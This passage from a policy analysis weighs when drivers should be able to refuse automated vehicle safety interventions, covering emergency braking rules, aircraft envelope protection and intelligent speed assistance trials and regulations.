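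A supporter of human-centred automation can accept all this and let the machine act first, but still insist that the person be able to cancel. The disagreement is therefore about whether the machine should yield once the person has refused.

A refusal is evidence, but not proof, that the machine is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the danger is real, and drivers refuse 80% of false interventions and 2% of justified ones. In 1,000 interventions, drivers refuse 80 of the 100 false ones and 18 of the 900 justified ones. Drivers who refuse are therefore right about 82% of the time. But with *B* = 100 and *C* = 1, the car should keep braking, because the remaining 18% chance of a crash is far above the threshold of about 1%.

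This conclusion depends heavily on *C*, which is probably higher than average when a driver refuses, since few people resist a harmless jolt. For a driver stuck on a railway crossing, staying put could be as bad as any crash the system prevents. If *C* equals *B*, the threshold is 50%, and the car should let the driver override it. The system usually can't detect which case it is in, and that seems to me a better argument for final human authority than the one about responsibility, though it works only if the driver has had time to understand the situation.

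### Soft and hard protection

A user can override a soft protection by persisting against its resistance, but can't override a hard protection. Itoh and Inagaki compared the two in a 2014 driving simulator study. When participants began to change lanes with another vehicle in the way, soft protection made the steering wheel heavy, but they could still change lanes by pushing harder. Hard protection prevented the lane change.

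Hard protection was better at preventing collisions, as one would expect when the other vehicle is really there, because soft protection lets a mistaken driver override it. Being able to override the system matters more if the sensor has mistaken a guard rail for a car, or if the driver is swerving to avoid a child. Soft protection also depends on the driver understanding why the wheel is hard to turn. The participants who resisted the motor in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues had no way to know that it was steering around something they couldn't see.

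Airliners have used both approaches for decades. In normal operation, an Airbus with electronic controls will not bank beyond 67 degrees or exceed 2.5 *g*, however far the pilot moves the stick. In a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back beyond 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can overpower it. (MCAS, which kept acting after the pilots had countered it, was a departure from this approach.)

Supporters of Boeing's philosophy cite a China Airlines 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 *g* while recovering, which bent the aircraft but saved everyone on board. Supporters of Airbus's philosophy reply that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without stalling. Both companies' airliners have very good safety records, so accident figures don't show which philosophy is better. After certain sensor or computer failures,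 Airbus aircraft remove the hard limits and give the pilot more authority, a feature that seems worth copying in cars.

### What the rules require

The 2016 amendment to the Vienna Convention requires an assistance system to be refusable only if it does not meet the international vehicle regulations. Such a system complies with the Convention if it "can be overridden or switched off by the driver" (English text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*, 2016). "Overridden" here means refused, as this report uses the term.

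The word "or" makes this condition weaker than it sounds, since an off switch in a menu satisfies it even if the driver can't cancel the system while it is acting. Exempting systems that meet the regulations is still sensible, because governments have already examined them and agreed on rules. For other systems, the driver's ability to refuse substitutes for that scrutiny.

A later amendment lets an automated driving system satisfy the treaty's requirement that every vehicle have a driver. According to an explanation of the proposal on a Finnish government portal, Hankeikkuna (2021), the amendment does not apply to the assistance systems covered by the 2016 text, so a car with emergency braking still needs a human driver.

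UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking (AEB), goes further than the treaty by requiring that the driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking as they happen. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), which would apply the regulation to new models from November 2027, reproduces its text. Any "positive action" that indicates the driver is aware of the emergency can count, such as flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. Manufacturers choose the actions and must give the list to the testing body, but the clause does not require them to give it to the driver.

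Drivers have little time to use this right. The regulation requires a warning 0.8 seconds before braking only at speeds too high for the car to avoid the collision completely. A car at 40 km/h stops in 2.2 seconds at the minimum braking demand of 5 metres per second squared, and in 1.2 seconds at 9. In town, a refusal will therefore often come too late to prevent the jolt, and will mostly let the driver get moving again.

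The regulation also permits an off switch, on several conditions.

- Switching off must take at least two deliberate actions.
- It must be impossible above 10 km/h, so a driver can't do it in anger straight after a false intervention on the motorway.
- A constant warning light must show that the system is off.
- The system must come back on each time the driver starts the car, not counting automatic stop-start.

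Someone who makes three trips a day would need about 2,200 deliberate actions to keep automatic emergency braking off for a year. That is a lot to ask of someone with a good reason to turn it off, but the requirement protects the next person who borrows the car.

Many cars also disable AEB when the driver switches off electronic stability control (ESC), which could let drivers easily bypass these conditions. The current version of the regulation requires two deliberate actions to disable AEB this way too, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes a proposal to extend the requirement to the older versions.

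### The American ban on an off switch

The US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) prohibits manufacturers from providing a control that puts AEB into a mode in which it no longer meets the performance requirements, according to the eCFR. There are exceptions for police vehicles, low-range four-wheel drive, tow mode, and the use of another vehicle system that interferes with AEB.

But the standard does not seem to prevent a driver from cancelling the braking with a pedal or the steering wheel. The ban covers controls that change the system's mode, and interrupting a single intervention isn't obviously a change of mode. The performance requirements don't mention cancellation either. Since the crash-avoidance tests never cover a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator, a car could apparently pass whether or not it yields to a firm press. American drivers may therefore have neither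 an off switch nor any guarantee that they can cancel the braking as it happens, although manufacturers that sell the same cars worldwide will probably keep the cancellation that the UN regulation requires.

Much of the industry opposed the ban. NHTSA records that several manufacturers and suppliers asked it to copy the UN conditions, while Toyota, Porsche and Hyundai wanted a control like the one for ESC. Commenters listed situations where braking could be harmful or pointless, including car washes, off-road driving, snow chains, and trailers without brakes, which can jackknife. The dealers' association cited a survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. MEMA, which represents parts suppliers, pointed out that drivers of many existing cars can switch AEB off where a structure predictably triggers it by mistake.

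The agency answered that an off switch would sacrifice safety benefits and was no solution to poor engineering. For trailers and snowploughs, it expects the car to detect the equipment and disable AEB automatically. This is a good answer for conditions that a car can detect, but it doesn't help someone whose car brakes every morning for the same harmless gatepost, because the car can't detect that it is making a mistake.

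NHTSA accepted that police need an off switch, because they sometimes ram a suspect's car or drive in tight formation. It limited the exception to vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies, and it required secure activation. So the agency objects to refusal by the general public, whose reasons nobody has checked.

### Mistake or refusal?

A driver who presses the accelerator may not be refusing an override, because they may have meant to press the brake. UN Regulation No. 175 sets rules for technology that addresses this mistake. The United Nations lists 59 parties that apply the regulation, though this doesn't oblige them to require the technology in every new car. Japan, which proposed the regulation, plans to require the technology in new automatic cars from September 2028.

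In the test, the car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the accelerator is pressed fully. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would without the system. The regulation covers only cars with automatic transmission. UN News reports that, in British crash data, seven out of eight cases of pedal error involved such cars.

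The car has to tell a mistake from a refusal by how common each one is. If drivers choose the wrong pedal in one of every 10,000 starts close to an obstacle, and floor it in half of those cases, 10 million such starts would produce 500 mistaken hard presses. If one in 100,000 of the other drivers floors the accelerator on purpose, that adds about 100 deliberate ones. About 83% of hard presses would then be mistakes.

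Now suppose drivers come up behind a slower car on an open road 10 million times. In 100,000 cases they floor the accelerator to overtake, and in five they press it that hard by mistake. A hard press there is almost certainly deliberate. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same press can reasonably count as a mistake beside a shop window and as a refusal of the override on an open road at 80 km/h.

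It can be hard to tell whether a driver means to override the system. A driver rolling through a car park at 15 km/h may feel the emergency braking start, panic, and stamp on the accelerator instead of the brake. Regulation No. 152 lists flooring the accelerator as an example of an action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, but this driver is not. Using the indicator is better evidence of awareness, because hardly anyone does that while trying to brake. Designers could also take into account which pedal the driver used last, or require a second press.

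When Japan made its proposal, the French expert asked about experience with false positives and the American expert asked about data on costs and benefits, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Work on a worldwide version continues. In March 2026, car makers and suppliers submitted a scenario for a driving-simulator experiment, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* page includes along with Canadian research tests. Such an experiment would be most useful if it included drivers who had a good reason to accelerate.

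### How often drivers refuse

Most American drivers who can switch off their lane-keeping systems now leave them on. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, report on 2,384 vehicles that owners brought to ten dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. Some form of lane system was on in 87% of them, compared with 51% in a similar study in 2016. They counted only systems that keep their last setting, because a system that turns back on at each start would be on even if the driver didn't want it.

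The 87% includes cars that only warn the driver. Among cars that could also steer or brake to stay in the lane, 76% had that function on, which is a better measure of how many drivers accept an override. The share ranged from 35% for Ford to 97% for Mazda.

Part of the rise may be because drivers leave a system on when switching it off is a nuisance. In 2016, drivers could turn off the lane system with one press of a button in every model but one. By 2023, just over half the cars had the control in a settings menu, and their systems were 15% more likely to be on, after adjusting for make, age and other factors. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), lead author Aimee Cox credits both explanations, calling the new designs "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying".

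Friction seems to account for the smaller part of the 36-point difference. If half the cars have menus, and menus make a system 15% more likely to be on, then the overall rate without menus would have been about 81%, only six points lower.

Better functions probably explain more. In 2016, only 44% of the cars could correct their own path, and their systems were 35% more likely to be on than those that only warned. If 99% of the cars could have done so, as in 2023, about 60% of the systems would have been on in 2016 instead of 51%. Many manufacturers have also replaced beeps with vibrations, which drivers find less annoying.

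The lane system was on in 99% of Mazdas with a simple button that keeps its setting, so making refusal easy doesn't have to lead to many refusals. However, Mazda and Volvo made up about two thirds of the sample, and their high rates exaggerate the overall rise. Use also increased within Ford, Honda and Volvo individually, so the mix of brands can't be the whole explanation. Leaving the system on doesn't necessarily mean that an owner is satisfied with it, since some people may not know they can turn it off.

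German truck drivers switch off safety systems much more often. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 drivers. They most often switched off lane-keeping assistance, at 56%, compared with 16% for intelligent speed assistance and 5% for emergency braking. Just over half found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying.

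The two studies measure different things. Cox and her colleagues recorded whether a system was on when the car arrived, while the truck drivers reported whether they switch it off, perhaps for only an hour. A truck also fills much more of its lane, so its system has more occasions to intervene. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) emphasises poor training, and 32% of the drivers had received no briefing. Training may help, but a system that keeps reacting to a correctly positioned truck will still annoy drivers.

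In both countries, drivers seem to refuse systems that act often and tolerate those that rarely do. Of 293 American cars whose front crash prevention kept its setting from one start to the next, 93% had automatic braking on. If an off switch led 7% of drivers to turn automatic braking off, and they were otherwise typical, roughly 7% of the benefit would be lost, or about 25 of the 362 lives a year that NHTSA expects its rule to save. The loss would presumably be smaller if the braking came back on at each start.

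Twenty-five lives are worth saving, but the estimate makes the ban look less essential than the agency suggests. The estimate could be too low if cars that meet the new standard brake falsely more often and more people want to turn the system off. But drivers turning it off for that reason would be a useful warning about the cars. Under Regulation No. 152, false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to switch the system off. If drivers can't switch it off, manufacturers have less reason to find out why they want to.

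### Seat belts, drones and headphones

The United States tried a safety override that ordinary drivers could not refuse, and abandoned it within about a year. Under federal rules, most new 1974-model cars would not start until front-seat occupants had fastened their belts. Belt use rose, but the system angered the public. A bag of shopping or a dog on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and some owners disconnected the system or kept the belts buckled behind them. In October 1974, Congress prohibited the safety agency from requiring such interlocks and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds.

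Nearly every time the interlock kept a car from starting because someone was unbelted, the danger was probably real, and wearing a belt takes very little effort. The interlock failed partly because its mistakes were obvious and left the driver stranded. When people can't refuse an override individually, they may refuse it collectively, and then even those who liked it lose it. American belt use rose from below 15% in the early 1980s to around 90% now, largely because states passed laws and police enforced them. The current dispute over detecting impaired drivers could end as the interlock dispute did if the detectors stop many sober people.

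DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to block its drones from taking off or flying in restricted areas, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. No law required the change. DJI argued that the operator should have final responsibility, and that the authorities could now identify drones in flight from the signals they broadcast.

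The old system caused problems for rescue teams and other pilots who had permission to fly but had to wait for an unlock. A few days before DJI replaced the blocks with warnings, one of its drones hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put a hole in its wing, so the blocks evidently didn't stop every dangerous flight. But a warning will do least for careless pilots, who are the most likely to dismiss it. Identifying the pilot afterwards may deter some people, but it doesn't undo the damage.

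Under European standards that took effect in 2013, a portable music player starts with a headphone volume limit of 85 decibels. Listeners can exceed it after acknowledging a warning, but cannot go above 100 decibels. The warning returns after every 20 hours of listening above 85 decibels.

This seems a good compromise, because the listener has to make a choice and gets regular chances to reconsider. The 20-hour interval is less well chosen. Sound at 100 decibels carries about 32 times as much energy as sound at 85, so 20 hours at 100 decibels delivers as much energy as about 630 hours at 85. A reminder based on accumulated sound energy would come much sooner for the people who need it most. Later standards allow this.

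### Does it matter who would get hurt?

A natural principle is that people may refuse protection for themselves but not for others. This fits headphones well and explains much of the anger about the seat-belt interlock. However, an unbelted passenger can injure others in the car, and a driver thrown out of position can lose control.

The principle works less well for emergency braking, because the override can endanger others. If a car brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind, a driver who quickly cancels the braking also protects the lorry driver. The principle fits worst for drones, where people in other aircraft bear nearly all the risk of a collision, yet DJI made its override easier to refuse.

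A refusal can be a waiver, by which the user accepts a risk, or evidence that the product has made a mistake. A waiver can cover only the user's own share of the harm, so in the formula it removes that share from *B* and leaves everyone else's. With headphones, this leaves nothing in *B*, so the product should accept an adult's refusal once they understand the risk. When a pedestrian is in front of a car, almost all of *B* remains, so the driver's willingness to take the risk is irrelevant.

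A user's evidence that an override is mistaken counts regardless of who would get hurt. A driver who can see that the "pedestrian" is a cardboard figure should be able to refuse, even though the protection was for someone else. The case for allowing refusal then depends on how well the act of refusing separates users with such evidence from users without it. Dismissing a drone warning separates them badly, because a rescue pilot with permission and a tourist without it tap the same button. DJI's old unlock process required better evidence but could take too long. For regular users such as rescue teams, checking permission once and storing it in the drone would avoid most of the delay. The American braking standard similarly allows verified police vehicles to have a switch that other vehicles can't have.

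## Speed limiters, from a warning to a fixed cap

Drivers can ignore a speed warning and override some speed limiters, but they cannot override Volvo's 180 km/h cap. Oliver Carsten, a transport researcher at the University of Leeds, took part in the main British experiments with limiters. His paper *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits* divides intelligent speed assistance (ISA) into three grades by how much freedom the driver has to speed. Advisory ISA warns a speeding driver, voluntary ISA holds the car to the limit unless the driver deliberately overrides it, and mandatory ISA makes speeding impossible.

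Any type of speed limiter would act far more often than emergency braking. In Britain in 2023, 44% of cars on 30 mph roads and 45% on motorways were above the limit, according to *The Presentation of Intelligent Speed Assistance Systems in Car Showrooms*. Since drivers tend to refuse systems that act often, a limiter's effect depends heavily on how easily they can refuse it.

### How the car finds the limit

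To find the speed limit, most cars combine a camera that reads road signs with satellite positioning and a digital map that stores the limit for each road. The camera can read temporary roadworks signs that the map lacks, and the map can supply the limit when a lorry hides a sign. Either method can be wrong. newmobility.news' *Could satellite speed control become EU's next road-safety battle?* (2026) gives the examples of a positioning system that puts the car on a parallel road and a camera that reads the sign for an exit lane.

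*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules. In a test on public roads, a car must identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. It must register a sign within two seconds of passing it. The test counts only signs that are undamaged, uncovered and properly placed, in weather that doesn't hide them.

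The rules also allow cars to display a country's default limit for the most common case, without adjusting for conditions that change it, such as rain or a trailer. In France the default motorway limit drops from 130 to 110 km/h in the rain, but a car that still displays 130 can comply with the rules. When a car has no reading and the limit displayed is only an assumption, it must show a question mark beside the number.

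### What the EU allows

New cars sold in the EU have had to include intelligent speed assistance (ISA) since July 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires that drivers be able to exceed the speed limit and switch the system off, but the system must be on again the next time the car starts. Manufacturers can choose among several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | When it starts | When it ends |
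|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound usually after 3 to 6 | Sound stops within 5 seconds |
| Flashing light, then a vibrating or stiffer pedal | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal usually after 3 to 6 | Pedal returns to normal within 12 seconds |
| Stiffer pedal alone | Within 1.5 seconds | Within 20 seconds |
| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | When the driver slows down or refuses |

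At a steady speed, the sound or pedal signal comes after three seconds if the car is at least 30% over the limit, and after six if it is barely over. These signals have time limits "to minimise driver annoyance". After five seconds of beeping, a driver can generally keep speeding without more beeping until the car drops below the limit and exceeds it again, or reaches a lower limit.

The Commission classes a pedal that pushes back as a warning, but it is closer to an override because a driver who presses no harder than before will slow down. It is a soft protection, like haptic shared control at the steering wheel.

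Speed control is a full override. The vehicle reduces engine power when it reaches the limit, and cars and vans may also brake, though no harder than 3 metres per second squared. Drivers can refuse, for example by pressing the accelerator harder or deeper. The manufacturer can't make pressing it to the floor the only way to refuse, but a driver can choose that stricter setting. This unusual option is rather good, because someone who tends to speed when late can make speeding harder for themselves in advance.

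A refusal lasts until the car slows to the limit, the driver takes their foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds, or a lower limit begins. On a long motorway, one firm press could therefore allow an hour of speeding.

ISA can also be easier to switch off than emergency braking. EU law requires a sequence of actions for emergency braking but sets no minimum for ISA, so a single button press would be enough. A driver making three trips a day would need about 1,100 presses a year to keep ISA off, half the minimum for emergency braking.

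### The Leeds experiment

The 2019 law left the choice of feedback open, so the European Transport Safety Council commissioned a study of what drivers would tolerate. In *ISA Interface Study*, Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues (2020) had 30 British drivers, half of them women, drive the same 14.3 km route six times in a moving simulator built around a complete car. They drove first without ISA, then with five different versions of it, in an order that varied between drivers. The route included every British speed limit and had no traffic to slow drivers down. Recorded phone messages, such as one from a delivery driver waiting for a signature, encouraged them to hurry.

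All five versions displayed the limit and flashed it when the driver was speeding. They differed in what else they did.

- The auditory version played three beeps every five seconds for as long as the driver was speeding.
- The haptic pedal became up to three times as stiff around the limit. Once the driver had pushed through to 6% above the limit, most of the extra resistance disappeared.
- The vibrating pedal buzzed for as long as the driver was speeding.
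- Speed control held the car at 98% of the limit. A driver could refuse by pushing the pedal down quickly, by at least 30% of its travel within a quarter of a second.
- The last version combined speed control with a pedal that vibrated if the driver refused and went above the limit.

After each drive, participants rated the system for annoyance from −50 (very pleasant) to +50 (very annoying), once imagining they were alone and once imagining they had a passenger. They also rated their satisfaction from −2 to +2 and their frustration from 0 to 100. Without ISA, average frustration was 40.

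| Version | Annoyance, alone | Annoyance, with passenger | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps | 15.5 | 24.4 | −0.78 | 55.4 |
| Haptic pedal | 3.2 | −1.5 | −0.08 | 43.5 |
| Vibrating pedal | 22.3 | 23.3 | −0.80 | 64.5 |
| Speed control with vibration | 9.6 | 9.0 | −0.53 | 47.6 |
| Speed control alone | −3.5 | −13.3 | 0.23 | 37.4 |

Speed control alone was the only version that drivers found satisfying on average, and they were significantly less satisfied with the beeps and the vibrating pedal. When drivers imagined having a passenger, they found the beeps significantly more annoying and speed control significantly more pleasant. Carsten and colleagues suggest that this is because a passenger hears the driver being warned but probably doesn't notice a limiter. So making an override more visible can have a social downside when other people can perceive it too.

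Drivers preferred the limiter even though it took the most control away from them, I think mostly because of what happened when they overrode it. It then stayed off until they were back within the speed limit, with only a flashing symbol as a reminder, whereas the beeping and vibrating versions continued for as long as the driver was speeding. The limiter was therefore the strongest intervention when drivers accepted it, but one of the weakest once they had overridden it.

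The speeds fit this explanation. Speed control alone did not significantly reduce average speed under any of the limits. The vibrating pedal significantly reduced it on the 30 and 40 mph sections, and was also the most frustrating version. None of the five versions significantly reduced average speed over the whole route. However, the participants were fairly law-abiding to begin with, and an average may not show a reduction in the fastest driving.

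The study is also a somewhat unfair test of the audible warnings the EU now permits, because participants in Leeds heard beeping until they slowed down. The Commission's rules, which came a year later, limit the beeping to five seconds. Shorter beeps would presumably have annoyed participants less, but might also have been easier to ignore.

### What American drivers say they would accept

An American survey found the opposite preference. Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *ISA in the USA?*, surveyed 1,802 drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They randomly assigned each driver to read about a warning, a pedal that pushes back, or a limiter. Drivers could override the last two by pressing the accelerator harder or using a button. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

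| Statement | Warning | Pedal that pushes back | Limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be acceptable | 63.8% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| I would keep it on | 60.6% | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| Acting at 1–2 mph over the limit would be acceptable | 33.2% | 30.2% | 24.8% |
| Acting at 5 mph over would be acceptable | 52.4% | 39.1% | 33.5% |
| Acting at 10 mph over would be acceptable | 79.2% | 57.7% | 54.4% |

After adjusting for age, speeding habits and other factors, Reagan and Cicchino found no significant difference in overall acceptability between the systems. But people were still 28% more likely to say they would keep the warning on than the limiter.

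The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Americans were judging a description of a warning that lasted three to five seconds, used an "unobtrusive" sound or a vibration, and stopped altogether after 30 seconds. The British drivers had spent a whole drive with a warning that had no such cutoff. The Americans also had to imagine the limiter, and it is easy to imagine one as worse than it is. The Leeds ratings seem the better guide to what people will do with a system in their own car, although they come from only 30 people who spent a few minutes with each version.

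The American survey is more informative about the threshold. More than twice as many people accepted a limiter that acts at 10 mph over the limit as one that acts at 1–2 mph over. If acceptance predicted use exactly, the strict limiter would have to prevent 2.2 times as much harm per user to do as much good overall. It might, but that isn't obvious, because both versions would stop the most dangerous speeding, which is well above the limit.

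A margin of 10 mph is much worse on slow roads than on fast ones, though. A car at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone has 78% more kinetic energy than one at the limit, compared with 31% more at 80 mph on a 70 mph road. A margin proportional to the limit would reduce this problem, and would be strictest near schools, where the survey's respondents were most likely to think ISA would work.

IIHS's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) is meant to balance effectiveness with acceptance. Its requirements cover the warning, the display of the speed limit, and the settings when the car starts.

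### Limiters on real roads

The best evidence on how often people refuse a limiter comes from Britain. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, lent 79 people a car with ISA for six months each. Half of the trials were in and around Leeds and half in mostly rural Leicestershire, with both private motorists and people who drove for work. The limiter was off in the first month, on for the next four, and off again in the sixth. Drivers could refuse it with a button on the steering wheel or by pressing the accelerator all the way down. They drove 352,109 km with the limiter on.

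The limiter significantly reduced the share of distance that people drove above the limit on 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph roads. It made no significant difference on 20 mph roads, or on 60 mph roads, where bends already kept most people below the limit. Fast driving fell much more than average speed did, which may partly explain why the Leeds simulator study found so little. Lai and Carsten, in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*, add that speeds varied less, which should itself prevent some crashes.

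But the effect depended on the limiter staying on. Overall, drivers sped no less in the last month than in the first. They apparently hadn't formed a new habit, and they were even more likely than before the trial to believe that speeding would make them feel good.

Drivers refused the system for less than a fifth of the distance on every type of road, and every group of drivers refused it for well under a fifth of the distance overall. They refused most on 70 mph roads. Refusal was higher among men, younger drivers and those who had said beforehand that they intended to speed. Lai and colleagues describe "a general tendency for those who need it most to use it least".

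On 30 mph roads, however, people who intended to speed refused the limiter about as often as the others did. The gap appeared on 70 mph roads. Compared with private motorists, people who drove for work refused it less often in town and more often on fast roads. So even people who like to speed seem fairly willing to accept a limiter where there are pedestrians.

Roads with a 70 mph limit have few junctions and their limits rarely change, so the map was probably right nearly all the time there. Most refusals on these roads were presumably waivers by people who knew the limit and wanted to exceed it. Some drivers may have had a better reason, because participants said they felt less safe with the limiter when overtaking or driving in fast traffic.

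Their attitudes were mixed but more favourable than the American survey would suggest. Satisfaction appeared to dip at first, then rise with experience. By the end, 54% were willing to have ISA in their own car if using it was voluntary, and 56% approved of making every driver use it. The support for compulsion makes sense, because being the only driver at the limit in fast traffic is uncomfortable, and that problem would disappear if everyone had a limiter. In the American survey, too, people who would want ISA if most other cars had it were more likely to say they would keep it on.

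Fleets have tried limiters that are harder to refuse. London tested one on two bus routes, chosen partly because they had many 20 mph streets and many collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. According to Carsten (2018), drivers could refuse it only in an emergency. The buses kept to the limit better, except downhill, where cutting the engine's power has less effect. They could also slow the traffic behind them.

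New York City uses a similar system on municipal vehicles. According to newmobility.news, the limiter stops the vehicle from accelerating further but doesn't brake it, and the driver can refuse it briefly in an emergency. The city began with 50 vehicles in 2022 and reported that they stayed within the set limits 99% of the time. That figure shows that the device worked, but without a comparison it doesn't show how much speeding it prevented. A more useful federal evaluation later found that drivers spent about 64% less time at more than 11 mph over the limit.

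*Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that speeding also fell in 13 commercial fleets with limiters. These companies had chosen the technology, often to save money on fines and insurance, so they may have been unusually keen to make it work. Employers also have a simpler justification than governments for using limiters, because they own the vehicles, pay for the crashes and can tell their staff how to drive.

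### When the car misreads the sign

In 2026 Thatcham Research, a testing body for British motor insurers, checked how well ISA in three cars reads speed limits on ordinary roads. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the results for the best and worst cars. Thatcham measured accuracy both by distance, as the EU does, and by the share of speed-limit changes that the car identified correctly. It ignored delays of up to two seconds.

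| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

Both cars pass the EU's 90% test, but the MG got about one in four speed limit changes wrong. The two measures can differ this much because most mistakes don't last long. Either the car corrects itself, perhaps at the next repeater sign, or it makes most of its mistakes on short stretches. If the stretches between changes were all equally long, a wrong limit would last for about a third of the stretch on average in the MG, and about a sixth in the BMW.

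Drivers notice changes in the speed limit more than the distance, so Thatcham wants regulators to count how many changes a system gets right. If errors were independent, even the BMW would get every change right on only 36% of trips with ten changes, and the MG on 5%.

Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham says their systems represent about 10% of those in new cars. The published percentages also don't separate limits that were too high from limits that were too low. A limiter that wrongly reads 100 mph is no worse than having no limiter, but one that wrongly reads 10 mph on a fast road would try to slow the car to a crawl. All three cars displayed limits that don't exist in British law, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham's Yousif Al-Ani, quoted in *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* (Doyle, 2026), wants cars to filter these out. That should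 be easy, but a wrong limit of 30 mph would still get through.

Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway reads a 50 km/h sign on the exit road. The strongest braking the EU allows for speed control would slow it by nearly 11 km/h every second. After two seconds, about as long as a surprised driver might take to react, it would be down to 88 km/h. A driver who can override the limiter by pressing the accelerator could stop the slowing there. If the driver couldn't refuse, the car would reach 50 km/h in less than six seconds, with motorway traffic behind it. Cutting the power without braking would slow the car much more gently, which is a good reason to use only that method in any limiter that drivers can't refuse.

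Too high a limit can also be dangerous if the car uses it to set its own speed. The Institute of Transport Administration's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026) warns of unwanted acceleration and harsh braking when ISA is linked to adaptive cruise control.

Thatcham expects drivers who see wrong limits to lose trust and switch ISA off. That is plausible, but it tested cars, not drivers. Better evidence should exist by now, because the Commission's rules require manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance people drive with ISA on and off, how often they exceed the limit the car has detected, and, where applicable, how long they leave the system on before switching it off. Manufacturers must report use separately for sounds, vibration, stiffer pedals and speed control. National authorities were to send the totals to the Commission in July 2024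 and at least every six months for the next two years.

No results appear to be public. Such results would be more useful than any study so far, because they would cover ordinary owners in their own cars and show whether people leave speed control on more than beeping warnings, as the Leeds ratings suggest. Even a high rate of use would be hard to interpret, since the system turns itself back on every time the car starts. The share of distance that people drive above the limit with ISA on would be stronger evidence.

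### Reports of a compulsory limiter in 2030

In 2026 several news sites reported that the EU wanted to make cars physically unable to speed from 2030. The story came from the Daily Mail, which quoted an unnamed source as saying "eventually we will just fix the speed of the car". The Drive's *The EU (Still) Wants to Control Your Speed Via Satellite* repeats the quotation. According to newmobility.news, the Commission has presented no such proposal, and InsideEVs' *The EU Wants To Use Satellites To Automatically Prevent Your Car From* also says there is no official plan.

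The reports also differ on whether drivers could override the limit. According to the Dutch newspaper AD, as summarised in IamExpat's *Could the EU automatically slow down your car by 2030?*, drivers could still briefly exceed it in an emergency. Such a system would be much like the limiters on London's buses and New York's municipal vehicles.

The Commission couldn't introduce a speed limiter that drivers can't refuse just by rewriting its technical rules. Under the 2019 law, which the Commission has to follow, ISA must not affect drivers' ability to exceed the limit. That provision was still in force in August 2026, and Parliament and the member states' governments would have to change it.

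Thatcham's results suggest that they would be unwise to do so soon. The strongest argument for letting drivers override a speed limiter is that they can often see the right limit when the car can't. As cars get better at reading limits, this argument weakens, and the remaining reason to allow an override is mostly the occasional emergency. A short override that expires automatically would be enough for that. It would also make deliberate speeding tedious, because drivers would have to keep renewing it, whereas the present EU rule lets them turn the limiter off for a whole motorway drive with one press.

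### Limiters for convicted speeders

American states have started to use limiters on drivers who have already been through the courts. Since July 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order a limiter instead of taking away the licence of someone convicted of a serious speeding offence. Washington State will begin using them in 2029 for drivers who have lost their licence for reckless driving or excessive speeding and want to drive again. Illinois has also turned to limiters for convicted speeders. In Britain, RAC's *Stop Excessive Speeders* supports trialling limiters for serious and repeat offenders.

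A court's finding justifies a limiter the driver can't refuse, because it is evidence that this particular person has driven dangerously. The British field trials also suggest that refusable limiters work least well for such drivers. A driver with a fixed limiter can still get to work, so they have more freedom than one with no licence and are less tempted to drive illegally without a limiter.

The finding that leads to a limiter should be about the driver, though. A bill in New York would also have applied to owners whose cars had collected many speed-camera tickets. Cameras usually identify the car, so an owner could get a limiter because a relative was speeding. A limiter also slows down everyone who drives that car, and it does nothing when the offender borrows another one.

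Washington's law lets the driver exceed the limit up to three times a month. This is a clever compromise because it leaves room for an emergency and makes routine speeding impossible. But three could be too few if the device often gets the limit wrong. A driver who passes 20 limit changes a day with a device as accurate as the BMW's would get about two wrong limits a day. If half of those were too low, that would be around 30 a month, and the driver could override only three. Court-ordered devices rely mainly on maps, so their error rate could be different, but a state that removes the option of refusing should find out the error rate before it punishes anyone for tampering with the device.

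### Top-speed caps

A fixed cap avoids almost all of these accuracy problems. It relies only on the car's own speed, so misread signs don't affect it, and the driver can learn about the cap before buying. But the same cap applies on a motorway and a school street. Volvo's cap of 180 km/h is far above the legal limit almost everywhere outside the unrestricted parts of German motorways, so it does nothing to stop someone driving at 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

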